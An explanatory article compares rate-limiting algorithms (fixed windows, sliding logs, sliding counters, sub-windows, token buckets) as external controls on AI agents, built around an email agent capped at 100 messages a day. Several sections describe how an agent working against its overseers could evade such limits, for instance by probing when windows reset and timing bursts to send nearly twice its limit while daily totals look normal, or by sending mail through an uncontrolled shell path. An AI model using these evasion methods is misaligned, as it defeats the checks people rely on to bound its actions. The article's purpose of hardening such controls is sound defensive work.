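# Token bucket, leaky bucket and sliding-window limits on the actions of AI agents

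## What does a limiter do, and how did network algorithms come to be used on AI agents?

Rate limiting caps how often something may happen in a given period, such as how many packets a computer may send onto a network in a second or how many requests a customer may make to a web service in a minute. Engineers worked out the standard methods for telephone and data networks in the 1980s and 1990s. Web companies adopted them, and developers now apply them to AI agents.

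An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and has access to tools. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a request, known as a tool call, to run a program with certain arguments, such as a message and the address to send it to. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

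A tool call is only text until another program acts on it, so it can be checked first. A limiter is a component outside the agent that admits or refuses each action before it takes effect. If a company allows the agent that handles its correspondence to send 100 emails a day, the model can still write a 101st request, but the limiter keeps that request from reaching the mail server.

The company could also tell the agent about the limit. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for holding agents to budgets, combines this with enforcement. Its prompts state the remaining budget so that a cooperative agent can pace itself, while an external monitor tracks consumption and halts the agent at the limit whether or not it cooperates. The monitor matters most when something has gone wrong, because a model that has misread its task, or is following instructions an attacker planted in a web page, may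 disregard a number in its prompt. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, Ansari (2026) similarly notes that controls outside a model can persist even if someone tampers with the model by training it further to remove its internal restraints.

### The admission decision

When a call arrives, the limiter first identifies the key, which is the identity whose limit the action counts against. A key may stand for one agent, one user account or a whole fleet of agents, and the choice of key can matter more than the size of the limit. With a limit of 100 emails a day per key, ten agents can send 1,000 emails a day if each has its own key, but only 100 if they share one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a shared limit for agents that use the same API key (the credential with which a program identifies itself to a web service). Google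 counts use of its Gemini models against the customer's project rather than the API key, so creating a second API key in the same project does not raise a developer's limit.

Next, the limiter works out how much of the limit that key has used. It does this from a record, which can be a single counter, a list of times, or a level that rises with each action and falls over time. The algorithms differ mainly in what they record. The limiter also needs to know how much the new action counts toward the limit. An email counts as one, but for some actions the amount isn't known in advance. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens (unrelated to the tokens in a token bucket), and nobody knows how many tokens a model will write until it has written them. *Agent Contracts* acknowledges that its monitor therefore cannot stop a single large model call from exceeding the budget, only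 the calls after it. Model providers use estimates. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Rate limits* that it estimates a request's input tokens at the start and corrects the figure as the request runs.

Finally, the limiter checks whether the action fits within the limit. If *u* is the amount the key has already used and *c* is the amount the action would use, the limiter admits the action when *u* + *c* is no more than the limit, and adds *c* to the record. Otherwise it refuses the action. Under a limit of 100 emails, a key with 99 on the record can send one more. A refused action usually leaves the record unchanged. But according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, unsuccessful requests also count towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending a refused request uses up its allowance.

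The limit, *L*, is the number of actions that the limiter should admit in a period, and the window, *W*, is the length of that period. In this example, *L* is 100 emails and *W* is 24 hours. The rate is the number of actions per unit of time, and *L*/*W* here is about 4.2 emails an hour, or one every 14 minutes and 24 seconds. A burst is a group of actions that arrive faster than *L*/*W*. An agent that sends all 100 emails at nine in the morning has the same daily rate as one that spaces them evenly over 24 hours, and the algorithm determines whether a limiter admits both. The algorithm also determines whether "a day" means a calendar day or any stretch of 24 hours.

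### Limits on the rate and limits on the total

A rate limit controls how fast an agent acts but doesn't cap the total, so an agent held to 100 emails a day can send 36,500 in a year without breaking its limit. Other limits cap the total without controlling the pace. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defence against attacks that make agents use up resources, allows an agent at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls in one run of a task, with a deadline of 2,100 seconds. These two totals alone would allow the agent to make all 400 tool calls in the first minute or spread them over the full 35 minutes.

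The unit of counting needs the same care, because one email to 500 recipients is a single tool call. *RATION* (2026), a system that controls what agents may access according to risk, uses a language model to extract any limits stated in the user's request. It distinguishes per-action limits, which cap a number within one call, such as the amount of a payment, from total limits, which cap the number of calls or the sum of such amounts across calls. The email agent would benefit from both, since a limit of 100 messages does little to restrict it if each message may go to the entire customer list.

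Some limits that look like totals are rates with a long window. Anthropic distinguishes "spend limits", which cap a customer's monthly cost, from "rate limits" on requests and tokens, but a customer that reaches its monthly cap regains access automatically on the first of the next month. The totals in *Bounded Autonomy* likewise reset with every run, so ten runs may make 4,000 tool calls. A non-refilling cap is a stricter limit, a total that is never restored by the passing of time and that only whoever set it can raise.

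### From telephone networks to web services

Jonathan Turner, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, described the leaky bucket in 1986. In his version, each user of a connection has a counter that rises with every packet the user sends and falls at a steady rate. The network discards any packet that pushes the counter past a threshold. The user chooses in advance the rate of decrease, which sets the average bandwidth, and the threshold, which sets the maximum burst size.

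Packet networks needed limits because many sources share each link. A traditional telephone call reserves a circuit for the whole call, even during silences. A packet network instead puts many irregular sources on the same link and relies on them not all sending at once, which works only if each source roughly keeps to the traffic it has declared. The problem became pressing with asynchronous transfer mode (ATM), a technology that telephone companies meant to carry voice, video and data in small, fixed-size packets called cells.

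*Performance Characterizations of Traffic Monitoring, and Associated Control, Mechanisms* (Berger, Eckberg and colleagues, 1990), from AT&T Bell Laboratories, reviewed four ways for an ATM network to check a connection against the traffic agreed at its set-up. Three of them closely resemble the limiters that developers now put on agents. One is the leaky bucket. Another is the "jumping window", now usually called a fixed window, which is a counter that resets to zero at the end of each period. The "moving window" limits the count in every stretch of time of a given length, so it must remember when each cell arrived (a sliding log). The fourth mechanism, exponential smoothing, sets each window's threshold using a weighted sum of what earlier windows accepted.

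They judged such schemes on how quickly they detect excess traffic, how often they raise false alarms over legitimate traffic, and how much margin they need above the agreed level. No scheme can do well on all three. Legitimate traffic is irregular, so a monitor with no margin either flags honest users or averages over such long periods that it reacts late. Berger and colleagues warned that a "sophisticated and malicious end-device" could use the margin to consistently send too much without the network marking any cell as excessive. This was a side remark for a network operator in 1990, but it applies much more directly to an AI agent that has begun to work against the people who set its limit.

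They proposed making the algorithm and its settings the agreement itself, rather than treating the algorithm as an imperfect measure of some agreed traffic level. Traffic is then excessive if the algorithm refuses it. The International Telecommunication Union and the ATM Forum, an industry body, took this approach in the ATM standards, defining a conforming cell as one that passes the generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA). A 2007 presentation to IEEE 802, the committee responsible for the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, introduced the GCRA as "yet another name for leaky bucket". Likewise, the email limit of "100 a day" does not specify exactly what the agent may do until someone names the algorithm.

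On the internet, the bucket also became a basis for guaranteeing service. *A Generalized Processor Sharing Approach to Flow Control in Integrated Services Networks* (Parekh and Gallager, 1993) showed that a network can guarantee users a minimum throughput and a maximum delay if it admits each user's traffic through a leaky bucket and divides its capacity by a suitable rule. The network can bound how long traffic waits because it has a known bound on how much comes in. *Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker and colleagues, 1997) wrote this into an internet standard. Under the standard, a token bucket, essentially a leaky bucket in reverse, describes a sender's traffic, and each router along the path uses that description to compute how it will treat the traffic.

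Web services faced a similar problem, with customers' programs in place of telephones and servers in place of links. The payments company Stripe described its limiters in 2017, and widely used gateway software such as Envoy and Kong has rate limiting built in. These limits were easily extended to agents because an agent reaches both its model and many of its tools through web services. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, cites Stripe, Envoy and Kong.

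### What the limits protect

For most of this history, the limits protected shared capacity. OpenAI says its limits guard against abuse such as floods of requests, give everyone fair access, and manage the load on its infrastructure. Anthropic and Google give similar reasons. When a customer slightly exceeds such a limit, the service may slow down for a while, but it mostly returns to normal once the excess passes.

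The limit on the email agent has a different purpose. Any mail server can send 100 messages in a few seconds without being overloaded. The company sets the limit because each message reaches a person, nobody reads it first, and nobody can take it back. If an employee checks the outbox once a day, the limit caps how many bad messages the agent can send between checks.

This changes what counts as a good limiter. When a limiter protects shared capacity, the average over all users matters a great deal, and a generous burst allowance helps customers whose traffic is naturally uneven. When it restrains an agent that may be misbehaving, the relevant figure is the maximum number of actions it can let through between one inspection and the next.

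The two purposes overlap. OpenAI advises developers who build on its models to protect against automated misuse by setting daily, weekly or monthly usage limits for individual users, and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds them. A limit that triggers human review is close to what the email agent needs.

### Practice in 2026

AgentWall (Aravind, 2026) is a safety layer that includes a limiter of the kind defined above. It sits between an agent and the user's own computer, intercepts each tool call, and allows it, denies it or asks the user. In one of 14 benchmark tests, Aravind limited the tool that runs shell commands to 30 calls in 60 seconds and then issued 35 calls in a row. AgentWall allowed the first 30 and denied the last five, logging the rate limit as the reason for each denial.

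The result confirms that the counter works but gives little evidence of which algorithm it uses. If all 35 calls had arrived within two seconds, a sliding log would have admitted exactly 30, as would a full 30-token bucket refilled at one token every two seconds. A fixed window would also have admitted 30 unless it reset partway through. Distinguishing the three algorithms would take a second batch of calls, sent at a well-chosen moment. Aravind also notes that the protection weakens if the agent can act through a path AgentWall does not intercept. For instance, an email agent that can run shell commands may have more than one way to send mail.

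The largest limiters that most agents meet belong to the companies that serve their models. These are the published arrangements, as they stood on 1 December 2026 for Anthropic, 26 September for OpenAI and 27 July for Google:

| Provider | Limits on requests and tokens | Key | Limits on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute | Organisation, with optional lower limits for each workspace | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month on the standard tiers |
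| OpenAI | Requests and tokens, per minute and per day | Organisation and project | $100 to $200,000 a month, by tier |
| Google | Requests and input tokens per minute, requests per day | Project | $10 or $200 in any ten minutes, on paid tiers where the limit applies |

Several limits apply to a customer at once, and reaching any one of them blocks further requests. In OpenAI's example, 20 short requests exhaust a limit of 20 requests a minute even if they use few of the 150,000 tokens allowed.

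The providers also replenish allowances differently. Anthropic uses a token bucket, which refills continuously, and warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. Google uses a fixed window for daily requests, resetting the count at midnight Pacific time, and a rolling ten-minute window for spending. An agent that uses both companies' models is therefore subject to three kinds of limit.

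None of these limits would hold the email agent to 100 emails a day. Start, the lowest of the three standard tiers in Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5. At one request per email, the request limit alone would allow 40 days' worth of emails in one minute. Anthropic sets separate limits for its Managed Agents service, including 300 requests a minute for creating agents, sessions and similar resources, but these also apply to calls to Anthropic rather than to what the agents then do. A company that wants to limit emails therefore has to count them as they are sent.

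## Why do fixed windows let through double bursts, and how far do sliding windows repair this?

A company that limits its agent to 100 emails a day has to decide when a day begins. The simplest choice is a fixed window that resets the count at midnight. It takes two stored numbers per key and a few lines of code, but it also allows an agent to send 200 emails in two minutes, 100 just before midnight and 100 just after.

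Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, gives a version that stores, for each key, a count and the start time of the window to which the count belongs. When the agent asks to send an email, the limiter takes three steps:

1. It divides the current time by *W*, rounds down and multiplies by *W* again, which gives the start of the current window.
2. If the stored start time is earlier than that, it sets the count to zero and stores the new start time.
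3. If the count is below *L*, it adds one to the count and admits the email. Otherwise it refuses the email.

Nothing actually happens at midnight. Monday's count stays in place until the first request on Tuesday reaches the second step.

### The double burst

Suppose the agent sends nothing on Monday until 23:59 and then sends 100 emails. The limiter admits them all, since they bring the count from 0 to 100. When the agent asks to send another at 00:01 on Tuesday, the limiter resets the count to zero and admits that email and 99 more. The agent has sent 200 emails in about two minutes, although it sent no more than 100 on either calendar day. Johnston (2026), in *Build 5 Rate Limiters with Redis*, describes the same problem for a web service that allows 10 requests in 10 seconds. Ten requests at second 9 and ten more at second 11 make 20 requests in two seconds.

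The agent can send at most 200 emails, or 2*L*, in any 24 hours, because a 24-hour stretch overlaps at most two calendar days and the limit allows 100 emails on each.

A double burst causes only a short spike in load on a web service, but it doubles the number of emails the agent can send between inspections. If an employee checks the outbox at nine every morning, a daily limit of 100 that resets at midnight allows 200 emails between Monday's check and Tuesday's. The agent can reach that total without a burst by sending 100 on Monday afternoon and 100 in the early hours of Tuesday.

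The company could instead reset the count at nine, when the employee checks. Each window would then run from one check to the next, so the agent could send at most 100 emails between checks. But this only works if the employee checks on time. If Tuesday's check slips to 09:30, the agent may by then have used Tuesday's allowance as well as Monday's.

### Starting the window at the first action

Another possible repair is to start the window when the agent sends its first email, rather than at a set time. The Python library `limits` does this, according to its documentation, *Rate Limiting Strategies*. Under a limit of 10 requests a minute, a request at 00:00:45 opens a window that lasts until 00:01:45. If 10 requests arrive in that window, the library refuses any more until it ends.

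This stops the simplest form of the double burst. If the agent sends its first 100 emails at 23:59 on Monday, they open a window that lasts until 23:59 on Tuesday, so the count doesn't reset at midnight.

But the agent can open the window with a single email and save the rest:

- At 09:00 on Monday it sends one email, which opens a window lasting until 09:00 on Tuesday.
- At 08:59 on Tuesday it sends 99 more, which brings the count to 100.
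- At 09:00 on Tuesday the window ends, and the agent sends another 100.

That makes 199 emails in about a minute. In general the maximum is 2*L* − 1, so the repair lowers the worst case by exactly one email. The documentation for `limits` also warns that bursts at the edges of a window can exceed the limit.

This version is worse for the company in one respect, because the agent controls when the window starts by choosing when to send its first email. The company can no longer schedule the reset to coincide with an inspection.

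The two versions are easy to confuse in code. Johnston describes windows set by the clock, with the window number included in the database key for the count. But Johnston's printed function uses whatever key it receives and sets the count to expire a fixed time after the first request. Unless the calling program adds the window number to the key, the window starts at the first request.

### The sliding log

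Both kinds of fixed window are flawed because a reset clears every recorded action at once, including one from a few seconds ago. A sliding log avoids this by removing each action only when it is *W* old.

The library ai-tool-guard, which developers put around the tools of an AI agent, uses a sliding log, described in its documentation, *Rate Limiting*. The limiter keeps a list of the times at which it admitted calls to a tool. When a new call arrives, the limiter deletes every time that is at least *W* old. If *L* or more times remain, the call is over the limit. Otherwise, the limiter adds the current time to the list and admits the call. Under a one-minute limit, a call admitted at second 59 counts until second 119, whereas a fixed window that reset at second 60 would stop counting it after one second.

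With a sliding log, the agent that sends 100 emails at 23:59 on Monday does not get a new allowance at midnight. At 00:01 the log holds 100 timestamps, all two minutes old, so the limiter refuses the next email. The agent has to wait until 23:59 on Tuesday.

The sliding log guarantees that no stretch of length *W* contains more than *L* admitted actions, however the agent times them. To see why, suppose that some stretch of 24 hours contained 101 admitted emails. When the last one reached the limiter, the other 100 were all less than 24 hours old. Their times were therefore still on the list, and the limiter would have refused the last email. (Implementations differ on an email exactly 24 hours old, which ai-tool-guard deletes and Guan's basic version still counts.)

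A sliding window suits a company that inspects the outbox, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the time of day. If the checks are no more than 24 hours apart, at most 100 emails go out between them. If the employee is sometimes late, the company can keep the limit at 100 and lengthen *W* to 26 hours, which covers checks up to 26 hours apart. Lengthening a fixed window would not help, since the agent could still send 100 emails on each side of a reset.

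The sliding window limits only how many emails the agent sends in any 24-hour period, so the agent may still send all 100 in a few seconds. After such a burst, the whole allowance returns within a few seconds the next day, because each email stops counting 24 hours after it was sent.

The limits library reaches the same decisions with a shorter test. Instead of counting the list, it looks up the *L*th most recent time and admits the request if that time is at least *W* ago. Its documentation gives an example with a limit of 10 requests a minute:

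| Time | Requests | Tenth most recent request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00:10 | 1 | None yet | Admitted |
| 00:00:20 | 2 | None yet | Admitted |
| 00:00:30 | 4 | None yet | Admitted |
| 00:00:50 | 3 | None yet | Admitted, making 10 |
| 00:01:11 | 1 | 00:00:10, 61 seconds ago | Admitted |
| 00:01:12 | 1 | 00:00:20, 52 seconds ago | Refused |

Under this test, a sliding log needs to store only the *L* most recent times, because older ones don't affect any decision.

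### What the log costs

Engineers have long treated storage as the drawback of the sliding log. In their 1990 review, Berger and colleagues rated the fixed window about as simple to build as the leaky bucket, and the sliding log as more complex because it has to store arrival times.

Guan compares the memory that the two methods use. A fixed window takes 16 bytes per user, 8 for the count and 8 for the start time. A sliding log takes 8 bytes for each stored time, or 8*L* bytes per user for a limit of *L* requests. With a limit of 100 requests, that is 800 bytes per user. For a million users, sliding logs take 800 megabytes and fixed windows take 16 megabytes.

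Guan labels these figures as including the storage overhead of Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory and that many limiters use for their records. But 800 megabytes is exactly 8 bytes times 100 requests times a million users, with no overhead added. In a footnote, Guan assumes 8-byte numbers and adds that actual use may "vary slightly". The real figure is probably several times higher. Guan's Redis version stores the time twice in each entry, once as the value Redis sorts by and once as the entry's content. Johnston's version adds a random number to the time in the content, so that Redis doesn't merge two requests from the same millisecond into one entry. This makes the content about 30 characters long. Redis also needs memory to keep the entries in order.

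For the email agent, memory use hardly matters either way. Even at 100 bytes per entry, a log of 100 emails takes only 10 kilobytes, and separate logs for 1,000 agents take 10 megabytes. The log takes a lot of memory when both the limit and the number of keys are large. Johnston gives the example of a limit of 10,000 requests an hour, where each customer's log may hold 10,000 entries.

Busy services can run short of processing capacity before they run out of memory. ClassDojo's *Even Better Rate Limiting* (2021) describes a sliding log in Redis that struggled as traffic grew. The more old entries there were, the longer they took to delete, so a client that sent requests quickly also made the limiter work harder. The engineers worried that their limiter could help a single address overwhelm the service it was meant to protect. Requests were already queuing and timing out when the engineers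 replaced the log with two counts per client. In their tests, the change cut the processor load on Redis from about 40% to about 1% under the same traffic.

### The sliding counter

ClassDojo's replacement was a sliding counter, which estimates what a sliding log would contain. The limiter keeps the count of the current fixed window and the count of the previous one. As the current window goes on, it gives the previous count less and less weight:

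estimate = previous count × (1 − *x*) + current count

Here *x* is the fraction of the current window that has passed. At 6 a.m., a quarter of the day has passed, so the last 24 hours include the final three-quarters of yesterday. The formula therefore counts three-quarters of yesterday's emails.

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, used a sliding counter in its rate limiter. According to Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, its servers shared a simple data store that could read a value, write it or add one to it. A sliding log would have needed too much memory and processing. A leaky bucket would have needed several operations to happen as a single step, which the store could not do. The sliding counter needed only two numbers and the operations the store supported.

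Desgats gives an example with a limit of 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three-quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5. Another request at that moment would raise the estimate to 50.5, over the limit. But the previous minute's contribution shrinks by 0.7 every second, so there is room for another request less than a second later.

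The formula gives the right answer if the requests in the previous window were evenly spread. Otherwise, its answer can be too high or too low.

The sliding counter is too strict when the agent was active early in the previous window. Suppose the agent sends 100 emails at five past midnight on Monday and then stops. By ten past midnight on Tuesday, it has sent nothing for more than 24 hours, so a sliding log would admit another 100. The sliding counter still counts 99.3 of Monday's emails and refuses the next one. By noon on Tuesday, it will have admitted only 50. ClassDojo notes that a client may have to wait up to two whole windows before it can use its full allowance at once.

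The limiter is too lenient when the agent was active late in the previous window. In ClassDojo's example, a client with a limit of 100 requests a minute makes all 100 at 0.99 minutes. At 1.25 minutes, about 16 seconds later, the limiter admits 25 more.

Implementations also differ on whether refused requests count. ClassDojo's limiter adds one to the current count before it decides, so refused requests carry over into the next window. If an agent asks to send 300 emails on Monday, the limiter admits 100, but Tuesday's estimate starts at 300 and stays too high until about four in the afternoon. Johnston's version adds to the count only after it admits a request, so Monday's refused requests don't affect Tuesday's estimate.

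### How an agent can exploit the counter

A sliding counter stops the sudden double burst. If the agent sends 100 emails at 23:59 on Monday, the estimate at midnight is still 100, and the limiter refuses the next email. But as Tuesday goes on, the limiter gives Monday's emails less weight, even though they were all sent within the past 24 hours.

Suppose the limiter admits an email if the estimate, with that email included, is no more than 100. If the agent has already sent *n* emails on Tuesday, the condition is

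100 × (1 − *x*) + *n* + 1 ≤ 100,

which simplifies to *n* + 1 ≤ 100*x*. The agent can therefore send its first email on Tuesday when 1% of the day has passed, its second at 2%, and so on, which is one email every 14 minutes and 24 seconds. It sends the 99th at about 23:46. The 100th would have to wait until midnight.

| Time on Tuesday | Monday's emails in the estimate | Emails admitted on Tuesday | Emails actually sent in the last 24 hours |
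|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 06:00 | 75 | 25 | 125 |
| 12:00 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 18:00 | 25 | 75 | 175 |
| 23:46 | About 1 | 99 | 199 |

The estimate never exceeds 100, but by 23:46 the agent has sent 199 emails in less than 24 hours. Some implementations allow 200. Johnston's code, for example, admits a request whenever the estimate before that request is below the limit, so the 100th email can go out just after the 99th. A sliding counter can therefore admit as many emails in a day as a fixed window can.

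A sliding counter slows the second batch of actions. Under a limit of 100 emails a day, an agent that sends 100 at 23:59 can send another 100 at midnight if the window is fixed, but only four in the following hour if a sliding counter is used. When a fraction *x* of the new window has passed, the agent can have sent at most about *L*(1 + *x*) emails, including the burst at the end of the old window, where *L* is the limit. This total is close to *L* a few minutes into the new window and close to 2*L* by its end.

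The agent can repeat this indefinitely. After a Tuesday like this one, it waits until 23:59 on Wednesday, when Tuesday's emails have almost no weight. It then sends another burst and spends Thursday sending the next 99. This lets it send nearly 200 emails within 24 hours every second day. It never sends more than 100 in a calendar day, so daily totals would look normal.

Scrimba's *Sliding window algorithms*, a lesson for programmers, compares how many requests each method admits around the boundary between two windows. With a limit of 100, a fixed window admits 200, a sliding log 100 and a sliding counter 101. The lesson says that a client could exploit the counter by bunching its requests at the end of a window, but that this would gain it "a handful of extra requests" and isn't worth defending against directly. That estimate of the gain is right for the first few minutes after the boundary,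 but over the full window the gain is 99 requests. A server can easily handle that many extra requests spread over a day, but the email agent could use them to send 99 more bad messages.

### Why tests on ordinary traffic found small errors

Cloudflare tested its sliding counter on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources when the product was months old. Desgats reports that the limiter wrongly admitted or refused 0.003% of the requests, and that its estimates differed from the true rate by 6% on average. It let through three sources that were each less than 15% above their limit, and blocked no source that was below its limit.

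These results are compatible with a worst case of 2*L*, because the size of the error depends on how unevenly a client spread its requests over the previous window. Suppose a client made 100 requests at random times in that window. About 50 of them would fall in the second half, usually give or take five or so. Halfway through the current window, the formula counts exactly 50, so it is typically wrong by only a few requests. If the client instead made all 100 at the very end of the previous window, the formula would miss half of them, but ordinary clients have no reason to time their requests like that.

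Most decisions are also easy to get right, because a small error in the estimate can only affect clients near their limit. A client that uses a tenth of its allowance stays far below the limit even if the estimate is 6% out. This would explain why estimates that are off by several percent lead to so few wrong decisions.

A percentage of all traffic is also a poor guide to any one client. Of 400 million requests, 0.003% is about 12,000. If one agent had sent 99 emails too many, it would have added less than 1% to that number, and the published percentage would have been the same. To restrain one agent, a company needs the maximum for that agent, which Cloudflare's test was not designed to measure.

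An agent can produce a double burst without malice. If a company schedules a large mailing for late evening and the agent then works steadily through the next day, the emails follow the pattern in the table above. An agent trying to evade its limit can produce the pattern whenever it likes once it has worked out when the windows begin, which it could do by noting when the limiter starts admitting emails again after a run of refusals. This is an example of the margin that Berger and colleagues expected a malicious sender to exploit.

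### Dividing the window into smaller parts

Some limiters fall between the fixed window and the sliding log, storing more than the fixed window's single count but less than the log's *L* timestamps. Such a limiter divides *W* into *k* equal sub-windows and counts the actions in each. When a new action arrives, it adds up the counts for the current sub-window and the *k* − 1 before it, and refuses the action if the sum has reached *L*. It drops the oldest count each time a new sub-window begins.

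With 24 one-hour sub-windows, the limiter adds up the counts for the current hour and the previous 23. The agent can still exceed the limit. Suppose it sends 100 emails at 00:59 on Monday. At 00:00 on Tuesday the limiter drops that hour's count, and the agent sends another 100. The two bursts are 23 hours and one minute apart, so 200 emails have gone out within 24 hours.

But the agent can't bring the bursts closer together than 23 hours. Any stretch of 23 hours overlaps at most 24 clock hours, and the limiter never lets 24 consecutive hours add up to more than 100. In general, the limiter guarantees at most *L* actions over a stretch of (*k* − 1)/*k* of *W*:

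| Sub-windows (*k*) | Length of each | At most 100 emails in any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | No guaranteed stretch |
| 2 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 | 1 hour | 23 hours |
| 1,440 | 1 minute | 23 hours 59 minutes |

With one sub-window, the limiter is a fixed window. Its guarantee covers a stretch of length zero, so two full bursts can be moments apart. As *k* grows, the stretch it covers approaches the full 24 hours and the limiter behaves more like a sliding log.

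The company can also close the gap completely by keeping one more hourly count. If the limiter adds up the current hour and the previous 24, every 24-hour stretch falls within the 25 hours counted, so no such stretch can contain more than 100 emails. But each email then counts against the limit for between 24 and 25 hours, which makes the limiter slightly stricter than a sliding log. The limiter stores 25 numbers whatever the limit is. This saves considerable space when the limit is 10,000, though when it is 100 there is little reason not to store all 100 timestamps.

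A sliding counter can use sub-windows too. ClassDojo suggests splitting a one-minute window into two halves, counting the current half and the one before it in full, and giving partial weight only to the half before that. This reduces the errors in both of its examples. The client that made 100 requests in the first quarter of a minute and returned a minute later can make 50 more requests, rather than the 25 the simple version allowed. The client that made 100 requests at 0.99 minutes can make none at 1.25 minutes, when the simple version allowed 25.

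However, finer sub-windows do not lower the maximum over the whole of *W*. Suppose the company splits the day into halves and the agent sends 100 emails at 11:59 a.m. on Monday. The limiter counts all of them until midnight, then steadily reduces their weight to zero by noon on Tuesday. As the weight falls, the agent can send 99 more, the last at about 11:53 a.m. It has again sent 199 emails in less than 24 hours, and the sub-windows have only made it wait 12 hours after the first 100.

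### Names that mislead

Developers can't rely on a method's name to know which guarantee they are getting, and "sliding window" is the most ambiguous name. In ai-tool-guard it means a sliding log, which admits at most *L* calls in any interval of length *W*. Upstash, which sells hosted Redis, also offers a "sliding window" limiter, but its documentation gives the formula for a sliding counter and notes that the formula assumes requests arrived evenly during the previous window.

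A more surprising case comes from *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which specifies how an application should expose its tools to AI agents and limit their requests. The paper presents what it calls a "fixed-window admission rule", in which the limiter admits a new request at time *t* if it has accepted fewer than *L* requests in the interval [*t* − *W*, *t*).

This interval ends at the new request, so it moves forward with each one. Requests don't share a starting point, and the count never resets. Despite its name, the rule describes a sliding log.

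| Source | Its name for the method | What the limiter counts | Most emails in 24 hours under a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan | Rolling window counter | Stored times | 100 |
| limits | Moving window | Stored times | 100 |
| ai-tool-guard | Sliding window | Stored times | 100 |
| Upstash | Sliding window | Two window counts | About 200 |
| ClassDojo | Sliding window or sliding counter | Two window counts | About 200 |
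| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed window | Requests in the trailing interval, according to the formula | 100 |

OpenPort's reference version allows 240 requests in 60 seconds for each combination of credential and network address. If the code follows the formula, an agent can make at most 240 requests in any 60 seconds. But Zhu and colleagues also call the software's limiter "fixed-window", and if that name is accurate, an agent can make up to 480 requests in a few moments.

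The proposed conformance check exceeds the limit and confirms that the server refuses the excess. Fixed and sliding windows would both pass, so the check would not show which one the server uses. For a limit of 240 requests per minute, a better test would send one request, send 239 more after 59 seconds, and then keep trying. A sliding log would admit one request at 60 seconds, when the first one expires, and no more until 119 seconds. A fixed window of either kind would reset before then and admit a couple of hundred requests at once.

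## How do token buckets and leaky buckets work, and when are they the same thing?

A token bucket keeps a balance of tokens instead of counting past actions as the window methods do. Each email uses one token, new tokens arrive at a steady rate, and the limiter refuses any email when less than one token is left. The bucket has a capacity *b*, the most tokens it can hold, and a refill rate *r*, the number of tokens it gains per unit of time. For the email agent, the obvious translation of "100 a day" is a bucket of 100 tokens that gains one every 14.4 minutes.

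### The token bucket

No timer has to add the tokens. The limiter stores the balance and the time at which it last worked that balance out, and it calculates the refill only when the agent asks to send something:

1. It finds how much time has passed since the stored time and sets tokens = min(*b*, tokens + *r* × elapsed time).
2. It stores the current time.
3. If the balance is at least one token, it takes one and admits the email. Otherwise it refuses the email and takes nothing.

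*An Informal Management Model for Diffserv Routers* (Bernet, Blake and colleagues, 2002) gives the same refill formula in an appendix on token buckets and leaky buckets. The document, RFC 3290, is a guide to configuring routers and not a standard, although it appears in the series where internet engineers publish their specifications.

Suppose the bucket is full at 09:00 on Monday:

| Time | Emails requested | Tokens before | Emails admitted | Tokens after |
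|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Monday 09:10 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Monday 09:15 | 1 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Monday 12:00 | 20 | 11.5 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Tuesday 15:00 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

The burst at 09:00 empties the bucket. Ten minutes later it has regained 10/14.4 of a token, which isn't enough for an email. By noon it has partly refilled, so the limiter admits 11 of the 20 emails and refuses nine. The agent then sends nothing for 27 hours, long enough for the bucket to gain 112.5 tokens, but the cap stops the balance at 100 and 13 tokens are lost.

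By noon on Monday the agent has sent 112 emails, because it used both its saved tokens and the refill. It can send at most *b* + *r*τ emails in any interval of length τ, or 200 in 24 hours.

The fractions in the table matter because if the limiter rounded the balance down to a whole number at every request, an agent that retried once a minute would earn 0.07 of a token each time, lose it to rounding, and never send another email. A limiter can also avoid this problem by leaving both stored numbers unchanged when it refuses an email, because the next calculation then covers the whole time since the last admitted email and gives the same balance.

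The size of each refill matters too. If all 100 tokens arrived together at midnight, the bucket would be a fixed window and allow the same double burst.

A limit of "100 a day" sets the refill rate but not the capacity. With a capacity of 10, the agent could send ten emails at once and then one every 14.4 minutes, and still average 100 a day in the long run. A capacity of one allows no bursts, but it also penalises any lateness. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, gives the example of a sender that may transmit one packet per millisecond. Suppose a packet due at 6 milliseconds leaves at 6.5. If the limiter requires a full millisecond between packets, the next one must wait until 7.5, although sending it on time at 7 would keep to the average.

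Bernet and colleagues point out that these losses add up. A full bucket gains no tokens while a packet is late, so a sender with irregular timing ends up below its promised rate. They advise making the capacity somewhat larger than a single packet. An email agent's timing is similarly irregular because it has to wait for a model to finish writing.

### Actions that cost several tokens

To limit mass mailings, the company could take one token per recipient instead of one per email. For an action that requires *c* tokens, the limiter checks that the balance is at least *c* and then subtracts *c*. Networks often do the same with packets, taking one token per byte.

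Suppose the bucket holds 40 tokens. A message to 30 people passes and leaves 10. A message to 15 people then fails, although a message to eight would pass. The message to 15 needs five more tokens, which take 72 minutes to arrive. If the agent sends nothing else in the meantime, the wait is (*c* − tokens)/*r*, where *c* is the number of tokens the message needs and *r* is the refill rate. If the agent instead uses each new token to email one person as soon as it arrives, the bucket never reaches 15 tokens and the larger message never goes out.

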